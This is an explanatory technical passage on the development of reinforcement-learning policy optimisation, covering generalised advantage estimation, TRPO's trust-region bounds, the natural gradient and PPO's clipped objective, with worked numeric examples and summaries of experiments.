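*Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reason to average rather than pick a single k. With γ = 1, an average with λ = (n − 1)/n has the same centre of mass as the n-step return, so λ = 0.95 corresponds to n = 20. In tests on a random walk, the two performed similarly at low learning rates, but the error of the single n-step return rose much more sharply at high learning rates, where noise matters more.

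### A four-token response

Suppose a response has four tokens and a final reward of 1, with γ = 1. The critic's values before the four tokens are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language-model report, shows that for this kind of reward, every residual except the last is the difference between successive values. The last is the reward minus the final value, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

| Token | Value before it | Residual δ_t (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
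|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after the second token, so λ = 0 makes that token less likely. With λ = 1 the token becomes more likely, because the response earned a reward of 1, more than the predicted 0.6. The advantage estimate changes sign at λ ≈ 0.46. The right update depends on whether the token was really a mistake, which can't be determined from one response.

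Code does not normally evaluate the whole sum for every token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual shortcut, which works backwards from the end:

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, with A_{T+1} = 0

At λ = 0.95 the steps are:

- A_4 = 0.3
- A_3 = 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585
- A_2 = −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.585 = 0.356
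- A_1 = 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.356 = 0.438

A response of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 such steps, whereas the separate sums would have about 500,000 terms.

The same pass can provide training targets for the critic. Adding each advantage to the old value gives 0.938, 0.956, 0.985 and 1. Schulman and colleagues instead used the plain return, which here would be 1 at every token. They also tried targets computed from the advantages and noticed no difference in performance. They updated the policy before the critic, because a critic that had already fitted the new batch perfectly would make every residual zero and give the policy no update.

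### The biases from γ and λ

Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimator Â_t "γ-just" if using it in place of the true γ-discounted advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

E[ Â_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ] = E[ A^{π,γ}(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The estimator gives the correct gradient on average if it can be written as Q_t − b_t, where Q_t is an unbiased estimate of the discounted action value and b_t depends only on what came before the token. Q_t contributes the correct gradient on average, and b_t contributes zero on average by the baseline proof. The estimator can therefore be biased for individual tokens without biasing the gradient. GAE with λ = 1 has this form however inaccurate the critic is. With λ = 0, the estimator is γ-just if the critic is exact and generally biased otherwise.

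For values of λ in between, write e(s) for the critic's error, V(s) − V^{π,γ}(s). Putting this into the GAE formula and collecting terms gives the average error of the advantage estimate, for a given state and token:

−e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ) Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l E[ e(s_{t+l+1}) | s_t, a_t ]

The first term is a baseline. The second causes bias unless λ = 1, where it vanishes, or it is the same for every possible next token, in which case it also acts as a baseline. In the tomato example, a critic that overestimated the value of the state after "No" by 4 changed the gradient from 0.72 to −0.24 at λ = 0. At λ = 0.95, the same critic makes the average credit for "No" wrong by only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the gradient is 0.67.

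A discount γ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic, because it changes the quantity being estimated. Discounting would make a short answer look better than an equally good long one, whose reward arrives later. Schulman and colleagues wanted to maximise the undiscounted reward and used γ only to reduce variance. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ adds far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate.

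### GAE as reward shaping

Schulman and colleagues also interpret GAE through reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Shaping adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms telescope, so the discounted return from s_t changes only by −Φ(s_t). This change is the same for every action, so the advantages stay the same.

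If Φ is the critic V, the shaped reward is the residual δ_t. In the four-token response, shaping turns the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.3. The total falls from 1 to 0.5, the original reward minus the starting value. GAE sums these shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ.

Shaping helps because it makes the consequences of a choice show up sooner. With an exact critic, a token's own residual contains its whole average effect and later residuals average zero, so cutting them off removes only noise. For the reply "No, legally", an exact critic gives residuals of −1.8 and 3. At λ = 0, "No" gets its true advantage of −1.8. At λ = 0.95, it gets −1.8 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.05, which has the wrong sign in this sample, although the average over many samples is still −1.8.

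When the critic is imperfect, later residuals also help correct its errors, so cutting them off too soon is risky. Schulman and colleagues put the effective cut-off at around 1/(1 − γλ) steps, which is about 17 for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, or 20 if γ = 1 and λ is unchanged.

### Earlier versions of the formula

Schulman and colleagues credit the formula itself to two earlier works. Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, arrived at it from the other direction. Yokoyama and Asada, in *Learning value function for efficient policy learning in actor-critic algorithms*, write out their algorithm. It keeps a running trace of past gradients, which fades by a factor β at each step:

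e_t = ∇log π(a_t | s_t) + βe_{t−1}

Each new residual then updates the policy in proportion to δ_t e_t, so it contributes to the update for an action l steps earlier with weight β^l. If the parameters stay fixed during the episode, summing the updates and grouping them by action gives each action the credit Σ_l β^l δ_{t+l}, which is GAE with β = γλ. The algorithm can learn while it acts because the trace doesn't require storing the episode.

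The journal version, *An Analysis of Actor-Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (2000), reports that the policy could learn fairly well with a critic too inaccurate for conventional methods, and that an accurate critic dramatically sped up learning. Both results fit the case β = γ, or λ = 1, in which the critic serves only as a baseline. Yokoyama and Asada explain that the critic then affects the variance of the update but not its average.

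Paweł Wawrzyński's paper *Real-time reinforcement learning by sequential Actor–Critics and experience replay* (2009) used a similar sum to learn repeatedly from stored data. *Autoreferat*, Wawrzyński's later summary of this research, gives the formula. It weights the residuals by (γλ)^k and multiplies each by a product of probability ratios between the current policy and the one that produced the data, capped at a constant b. The cap limits the variance but adds some bias. For data from the current policy, the ratios are all 1, and with b at least 1 the formula reduces to GAE over a fixed number of steps. With this method, the simulated two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to run after four hours of simulated time.

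The 2015 paper added a more general analysis, which made the estimator usable with other policy-gradient algorithms and with large batches of data.

### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on four simulated control tasks. They varied γ and λ and trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

| Task | Runs per setting | Best results |
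|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 21 | γ from 0.96 to 0.99, λ from 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Walking on two legs in 3D | 9 | γ from 0.99 to 0.995, λ from 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Walking on four legs in 3D | 5 | λ = 0.96 (γ fixed at 0.995) |
| Standing up from lying down | 5 | λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 about equal (γ fixed at 0.995) |

The cart-pole task used a simple linear policy. For the 3D robots, the policy and the critic were separate neural networks, each with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. The two-legged robot had 10 motors and a state described by 33 numbers. It earned reward for moving forward, with small penalties for effort and for hard impacts. After 1,000 updates of 50,000 time steps each, or 5.8 days of simulated time, it had a fast and stable gait.

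To measure what the critic contributed, the team also ran versions with a baseline that depended only on the time step. On the standing-up task, a critic helped at every setting. But relying on it completely (λ = 0) worked badly, which the team attributed to too much bias. The evidence against λ = 1 is less consistent, since it did as well as λ = 0.96 on the standing-up task. The tests on the last two tasks were also small, because each run took about four hours on a 32-core machine.

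*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes λ = 0.95 as a common starting point. In the robot experiments, however, the robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, and the best γ was always below 1. In RLHF with γ = 1 and one final reward, that reward has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic. The robot experiments give little guidance on whether λ = 0.95 is a good choice for long responses, which later became a research question.

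## 2002 to 2015: bounds on how far a policy may move

The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change a policy but not the distance. Generating each batch of responses takes a lot of computation, so large steps would be more efficient. However, a batch from the old policy holds little information about a very different one. In principle, multiplying each response's reward by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies corrects for the mismatch. For a response of 500 tokens, this weight is a product of 500 token ratios. It is about 5 × 10²⁰ if every ratio is 1.1 and about 10⁻²³ if every ratio is 0.9, so a handful of responses would determine the whole estimate.

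*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an extreme case. An agent must cross a chain of 50 states, and two of its three actions move it backwards. If it chooses at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Data from a policy that got there sooner would need exponentially large weights. The paper instead compares policies through advantages.

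### The performance difference lemma

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy, E_π[ Σ_t γ^{t−1} R_t ]. For any two policies that start from the same prompts,

J(π) − J(π_old) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^{t−1} A_old(s_t, a_t) ]

The responses come from the new policy π, but A_old is each token's advantage under the old one. The proof uses the same telescoping sum as GAE. In text generation the next state is certain, so the advantage of a token is exactly R_t + γV_old(s_{t+1}) − V_old(s_t). In the discounted sum, every value except the first cancels:

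Σ_t γ^{t−1} A_old(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t γ^{t−1} R_t − V_old(s_1)

The first term on the right averages to J(π) over the new policy's responses. The second averages to J(π_old), because V_old(s_1) is the old policy's expected return from the prompt.

Performance therefore cannot fall if the new policy's average advantage is zero or more at every state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that estimation errors usually make this average negative at some states. Kakade and Langford cite a bound for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its performance can drop by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the value estimates, which is 198 times that error at γ = 0.99.

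### The surrogate objective

The lemma requires responses from the new policy, which do not exist yet. To see where they matter, write d_π(s) for the expected number of discounted visits to state s, and group the sum by state:

J(π) = J(π_old) + Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_old(s, a)

The surrogate objective replaces the new policy's visits with the old policy's:

L(π) = J(π_old) + Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_old(s, a)

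Samples from the old policy are enough to estimate it, because the inner sum equals the average, under the old policy, of the probability ratio times the advantage, ρ_t A_old(s_t, a_t). Each term contains one token's ratio instead of a product of 500 ratios.

Suppose a new policy for the tomato example changes all three choices, with γ = 1.

| State | Change | Average advantage of the new policy | Old visits | New visits |
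|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| After "Yes" | "obviously" from 0.5 to 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| After "No" | "legally" from 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With the old visits, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.1. With the new visits, the lemma gives the true change, 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1. The new policy gets worse after "Yes" and better after "No", but it also says "Yes" more often, which the surrogate does not account for.

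The surrogate L is reliable for small policy changes because it matches J in both value and gradient at π = π_old. The values match because the old policy's average advantage is zero at every state. By the product rule, the gradient of J has one part from the change in visits and one from the change in token probabilities. The first part is zero because it multiplies ∇d_π(s) by that average advantage, Σ_a π_old(a | s) A_old(s, a). This leaves the second part, which is the gradient of L.

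### A safe step for mixtures

Kakade and Langford wanted to know how far the agreement extends. Their conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way towards a target policy π′:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π_old(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

If the target is the new policy in the table, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.1α, while the true change is 0.1α − 0.2α². The two have the same slope at α = 0, and the gap between them grows with the square of the step. The true gain is largest at α = 0.25, and beyond α = 0.5 the update makes the policy worse.

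The surrogate is exact until the first token that comes from π′, because up to then the new policy visits the same states as the old one. An error therefore requires two tokens from π′, one that leads to an unexpected state and another chosen there, which is why the error scales with α². For two undiscounted tokens, Kakade and Langford's argument limits the error to 2α² times the target policy's largest average advantage at any state, here 1. The guaranteed gain is then 0.1α − 2α², which is greatest at α = 0.025. This is a tenth of the best step, so the bound is conservative.

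### The TRPO bound

Neural networks do not normally form mixtures of this kind. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies, as the basis for TRPO, the method that trained the policies in the GAE experiments. Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage. Then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4γA_max α² / (1 − γ)²

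In one proof from "Trust Region Policy Optimization", both policies write a response using shared random numbers. If two distributions are a total variation distance α apart, one can draw a token from each so that the tokens match with probability 1 − α.

- At any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αA_max in size. The old policy's average is zero, the two choices differ with probability at most α, and a different choice changes the advantage by at most 2A_max.
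- After t tokens, the two responses are still identical with probability at least (1 − α)^t, and while they are identical the surrogate makes no error.
- Once they have parted, the average advantages at their two states differ by at most 4αA_max. The expected error at that token is therefore no more than 4αA_max(1 − (1 − α)^t).

The discounted sum of these errors is at most the penalty in the bound. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts its analysis from this result.

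Pinsker's inequality converts total variation into KL divergence:

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p ‖ q)

In the earlier example, where the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the squared distance is 0.16. Half the KL divergence is 0.18 in one direction and 0.26 in the other. Schulman and colleagues used a looser version without the ½, which gives

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old ‖ π), where C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

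Pinsker's inequality would halve C.

The maximum over states is awkward, because a language model has an astronomical number of possible states and a batch contains few of them. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) replaced it with an average. The fuller version comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, who wanted robots to respect safety limits throughout training:

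J(π) ≥ L(π) − 2γĀ_max / (1 − γ)² · E_s[ TV(π_old, π) ]

The average is over the states that the old policy visits, and Ā_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. If a policy changes completely at one visited state in a thousand and nowhere else, its largest distance is 1 but its average distance is 0.001.

The constant is now 2 instead of 4, but Ā_max can be as large as 2αA_max. Substituting 2αA_max for Ā_max, and the largest distance for the average, recovers the TRPO bound with its constant of 4. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the two papers for a bound that combines the constant 2 with A_max and α², but neither theorem gives that combination.

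### Why the bound prevents a decline

Let M(π) = L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old ‖ π), the right-hand side of the TRPO bound. At π = π_old the penalty is zero, so M(π_old) = J(π_old). If π_new maximises M, then

J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π_old) = J(π_old)

The first step follows from the bound, and the second holds because π_old was one of the candidates. If no candidate has a higher M, the policy does not change. Repeating the update therefore never lowers the policy's performance. Schulman and colleagues place the method in the minorise-maximise family, which also includes expectation-maximisation.

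The argument needs exact advantages. If M contains estimates, it may exceed the true performance, and the first inequality can fail. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes the same weakness in policy iteration, which improves steadily when a table stores every value but may not when a network approximates them. Kakade and Langford's algorithm does allow for estimation error. It samples enough data to estimate each update's gain within a set tolerance, and stops when the estimated gain is too small to trust.

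### Steps too small to use

At γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient is

C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² × A_max = 39,600 A_max

With γ = 0.99, the surrogate can gain at most 2αA_max / (1 − γ) = 200αA_max. If the largest KL divergence is D, then α ≤ √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality. The gain can therefore exceed the penalty only if 200√(D/2) > 39,600D, which requires D to be below about 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues used the same γ in their experiments and allowed an average divergence of 0.01, nearly 800 times as much.

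In terms of total variation, the original bound cannot guarantee a gain from an update that moves more than about 0.5% of the probability at any state. C grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the undiscounted returns of RLHF. Qi and colleagues derived separate bounds for that case.

### The practical algorithm

TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit κ on the average KL divergence (many papers write δ for this limit):

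maximise L(π_θ) subject to E_s[ KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ] ≤ κ

The policies that satisfy the limit form the trust region. Schulman and colleagues preferred a limit because they found it hard to choose a penalty coefficient that worked reliably.

To solve the problem, TRPO approximates both parts near the old weights. Let Δ be the change in the weights and g the gradient of the surrogate. The gain in L is roughly gᵀΔ. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at Δ = 0, so its leading term is quadratic, ½ΔᵀFΔ. The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix:

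F = E[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ]

It measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. The approximate problem has an exact solution:

Δ = √( 2κ / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) · F⁻¹g

In the earlier tomato example with one weight u and P("Yes") = σ(u) = 0.6, F is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and g is 0.72. With κ = 0.01, the step is √(0.02/0.24) ≈ 0.29, which raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.667. The actual KL divergence is 0.0098, close to the 0.01 given by the quadratic approximation.

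For a large network, F is too big to store. TRPO's Atari policy had 33,500 weights, so its Fisher matrix would have 1.1 billion entries. The conjugate gradient method solves Fx = g without storing F, using only products of F with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten iterations were enough, and using a tenth of the data for these products kept their total computation close to that of one gradient.

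A line search then checks the step against the sampled surrogate and KL divergence themselves. If the surrogate has not improved, or the divergence is over the limit, the algorithm shrinks the step and tries again. Without this check, TRPO occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

### The natural gradient

The direction F⁻¹g was already known as the natural policy gradient. Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001) proposed it because the ordinary gradient depends on the units chosen for the weights. If a weight u is written as 10v, an ordinary gradient step in v moves u 100 times as far as a step in u would, with one factor of 10 coming from the gradient and the other from converting v back to u. Measuring distance by the change in probabilities removes this dependence.

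The two gradients also behave differently when a policy is nearly certain. Kakade and Brantley show this in their course slides *Natural Policy Gradient* with a policy that has one weight and two actions. In the tomato example, the ordinary gradient is 3p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "Yes". It falls from 0.72 at p = 0.6 to 0.03 at p = 0.99, so learning slows down. The natural gradient divides this by F, which is p(1 − p), so it is 3 at both points.

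Kakade also tested both gradients on a two-state problem. The ordinary gradient learned faster in the state that the policy visited more, which reduced the other state's share of visits from 20% to about one in ten million before learning recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. It also did far better at Tetris, although the ordinary gradient eventually caught up on a smaller board.

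The natural policy gradient normally multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed step size. TRPO instead rescales every step to reach the maximum allowed KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues compared the two methods on a cart-pole task and three simulated robots, with five runs each. Both methods did well on the cart-pole and the swimming robot, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forwards, even though the natural gradient used the best of a range of step sizes.

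### Guarantees lost in practice

Each approximation in TRPO removes part of the argument that performance cannot fall.

| Theory | TRPO | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with coefficient C | Fixed limit κ | The update no longer maximises a lower bound |
| Largest KL divergence | Average KL divergence | The policy can change greatly at rare states |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from samples | An apparent gain may be noise |
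| Exact optimisation | Approximate step and line search | The step may not be the best in the trust region |

Achiam and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for the average limit. With exact advantages and an exact solution, one update can lower performance by at most √(2κ) · γĀ_max / (1 − γ)². At κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400 Ā_max. The performance difference lemma already limits the loss from any update to Ā_max / (1 − γ), or 100 Ā_max, so the guarantee adds nothing at these settings. At γ = 0.99, it improves on the lemma's bound only when κ is below about 0.00005.

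The case for TRPO's step sizes is therefore experimental. Schulman and colleagues could test the limit on the largest divergence only on the cart-pole task, where TRPO learned somewhat more slowly than with the limit on average divergence but behaved similarly. They report that TRPO tended to improve steadily with little tuning. The Atari evidence is thinner, with one run per game. The version that sampled whole trajectories beat deep Q-learning, then a leading method, on four of seven games. TRPO's second-order calculations are hard to scale to large models, and PPO later replaced them with clipping, which needs only ordinary gradients.

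## 2017 to 2021: the PPO clipped objective and tests of what it does

TRPO takes one large step per batch and needs conjugate gradients and a line search to find it. It also does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a single network that serves as both policy and critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler method, PPO, which takes many ordinary gradient steps on each batch. To keep the policy near π_old, PPO changes the surrogate objective so that moving a probability ratio far from 1 brings no further gain.

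### The clipped objective

The objective compares two versions of each term in the surrogate and keeps the smaller:

L^CLIP(θ) = E_t[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

The average is taken over the actions in the batch, which for a language model are tokens. The clip function leaves ρ_t unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and there are four cases outside them.

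| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |

The gradient vanishes when a good token is already much more likely than it was, or a bad token much less likely. It remains when the ratio has moved the wrong way. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, write out the gradient in a form equivalent to

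∇L^CLIP = E_t[ m_t ρ_t A_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

where m_t is 0 if the ratio has moved by at least ε in the direction that the advantage favours, and 1 otherwise. The ratio also acts as a weight. A good token whose ratio has fallen to 0.5 gets only half the push that it would get at a ratio of 1.

Without the minimum, all four cases would have zero gradient, so a good token that had become half as likely would get no gradient to raise its probability again. Ratios can move the wrong way because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token may lower the probability of another. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, removed the minimum and found that the algorithm failed on every simulated robot task they tried.

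### A lower bound on the surrogate only

The clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. It can still exceed the policy's true performance, because the surrogate may overestimate that performance.

In the tomato example, suppose an update raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.641 and, after "Yes", that of "obviously" from 0.5 to 0.6. Every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping changes nothing. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.123 at the prompt and a loss of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 after "Yes", a net gain of 0.003. But the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.795. The surrogate misses this because it weights the loss after "Yes" by how often the old policy says "Yes". TRPO's bound subtracts a penalty for this error, but the clipped objective does not.

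### Why reusing a batch makes clipping matter

Every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient on each batch is the ordinary policy gradient, and an algorithm that took only one step per batch would never clip. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 time steps, split them into minibatches of 64 and went through them 10 times. This gives 320 gradient steps per batch, and clipping can affect all but the first. They report that taking many steps on the same data with the plain policy-gradient loss often led to "destructively large policy updates".

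In the tomato example, let p be the probability that the first token is "Yes", and take the exact advantages of 1.2 for "Yes" and −1.8 for "No". The predicted gain under the unclipped surrogate is 1.2p − 1.8(1 − p) = 3p − 1.8, so repeated steps would push p towards 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the term for "No" becomes constant once its ratio falls to 0.8, at p = 0.68, and the term for "Yes" does so once its ratio reaches 1.2, at p = 0.72. The clipped objective therefore has a slope in p of 3 up to 0.68, 1.2 from there to 0.72, and zero after that.

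Small steps would therefore stop just past p = 0.72, but a single large step could land at p = 0.9. The objective has the same value there as at 0.72, and its gradient is zero, so it would not move the policy back.

### The adaptive KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty:

L^KL(θ) = E_t[ ρ_t A_t − ω KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ]

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" calls the KL penalty coefficient β, but it is a different quantity from the β of RLHF, so it is written ω here. The adaptive version adjusts ω after each batch to keep the KL divergence near a target. ω is halved if the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubled if it is above 1.5 times the target. For a target of 0.01, these limits are about 0.0067 and 0.015. The algorithm was not very sensitive to the values 1.5 and 2, or to the starting value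 of ω.

Unlike clipping, the penalty can reverse an overshoot. With ω = 3, the penalised objective for the first tomato token is largest at p = √0.6 ≈ 0.775. At p = 0.9 its slope is 3 − 3 × 3.33 = −7, so the next step lowers p.

### The critic's loss and the entropy bonus

If the policy and the critic share a network, one objective has to train both:

E_t[ L_t^CLIP − c_1 (V(s_t) − V_t^target)² + c_2 S(π_θ)(s_t) ]

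The squared error trains the critic. S is the entropy, −Σ_a π_θ(a | s) log π_θ(a | s), which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. It is 0.67 when "Yes" has probability 0.6 and falls to 0.06 when nearly all the probability is on "Yes", at 0.99. The entropy bonus discourages this concentration from happening too early. Schulman and colleagues set c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 0.01 for Atari games. When they compared objectives on robot tasks, they used separate networks for the policy and the critic and no entropy bonus.

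### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated control tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | None | −0.39 |
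| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | ω = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Limiting the policy clearly helped in this set-up, although the unrestricted version's negative score comes from one task, Half-Cheetah, where it did far worse than a random policy. The evidence that clipping works better than a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped version beat the best penalised one by 0.08, which is less than the 0.12 drop from changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3. The results table has no error bars, and three seeds per task is a small sample.

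With ε = 0.2, PPO also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. The comparison on 49 Atari games included A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, and ACER, which also stores and reuses old experience. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. PPO therefore tended to learn faster, but ACER more often finished with the better policy.

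### Ratios outside the clip range

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from going there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the first step on each batch is a step towards maximising the unclipped surrogate. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate, so it can take the policy arbitrarily far. Once a ratio passes the limit in the direction its advantage favours, its own term in the objective has zero gradient and can't bring it back.

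The ratio may even move further outside the range. Wang and colleagues prove this by considering a small step along the gradient of the whole objective. To first order, the step changes ρ_t by the step size times the inner product of ∇L^CLIP and ∇ρ_t. The clipped token contributes nothing to ∇L^CLIP, but the other tokens do. If the inner product has the same sign as A_t, the step moves the ratio further out. Across a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum can add to the problem because it carries over part of earlier gradients.

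The upper limit was 1.2, but Wang and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on their robot tasks. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios fell outside the clip range. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) links the problem to reusing data. PPO with 10 passes over each batch consistently broke the ratio limit, while PPO with a single pass stayed within it.

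Keeping every sampled ratio within the range would still not limit the KL divergence. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. An update could change the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence of π_old from the new policy is about 1.2, or 120 times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. The divergence grows without bound as the last probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for three or more discrete actions and for normally distributed continuous actions. The problem cannot arise in this way with only two actions, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

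In practice, the average divergence can stay small anyway. Engstrom and colleagues measured it during training on Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot. When well tuned, PPO and TRPO both kept the mean KL divergence under control, although neither kept the largest ratio within PPO's limits. How PPO's divergence changed during training also depended on details outside the clipped objective. In the standard implementation it rose until about halfway through training and then fell, while in a stripped-down version it tended to keep rising.

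### How well the surrogate predicts reward

A trust region is useful only if the surrogate is accurate inside it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* by moving the policy along PPO's and TRPO's update directions and measuring the actual reward. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together. Later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Estimating the surrogate from far more data largely fixed the mismatch for TRPO, but PPO's steps still led to lower reward, so sampling noise alone did not explain PPO's error.

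The gradient estimates were also poor. Ilyas and colleagues compared estimates from about 2,000 samples, the usual number, with a nearly exact gradient from ten million. The two were often only weakly aligned, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The critic fitted its training targets well, but on the two-legged Walker2d task its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. The critic still helped, because agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

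All these agents improved during training, so PPO can work without the accurate gradients and reliable surrogate that its derivation assumes, though these measurements don't show why. The measurements come from robot tasks with small batches, so the errors may be larger or smaller for language models.

### The role of implementation details

OpenAI's standard PPO code contained many features that the 2017 paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine:

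- clipping the critic's loss
- rescaling rewards
- a special initialisation of the weights
- lowering the learning rate during training
- limiting the size of rewards
- normalising the robot's observations
- limiting the size of those observations
- tanh activation functions
- limiting the overall size of the gradient

Clipping the critic's loss, for example, replaces the squared error with the larger of two errors:

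max[ (V − V^target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V^target)² ]

Here V_old is the critic's previous prediction. The team tested the first four features in all 16 combinations on Humanoid and Walker2d. For each combination, they chose the best learning rate and trained five agents with it. Reward scaling, the initialisation and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its best scores.

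Engstrom and colleagues then tested these details separately from the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO-M is PPO without these details, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. The team also tuned a version of PPO that kept such details but had no clipping. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Extra features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
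| PPO-M | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | Tuned set | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | Tuned set | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

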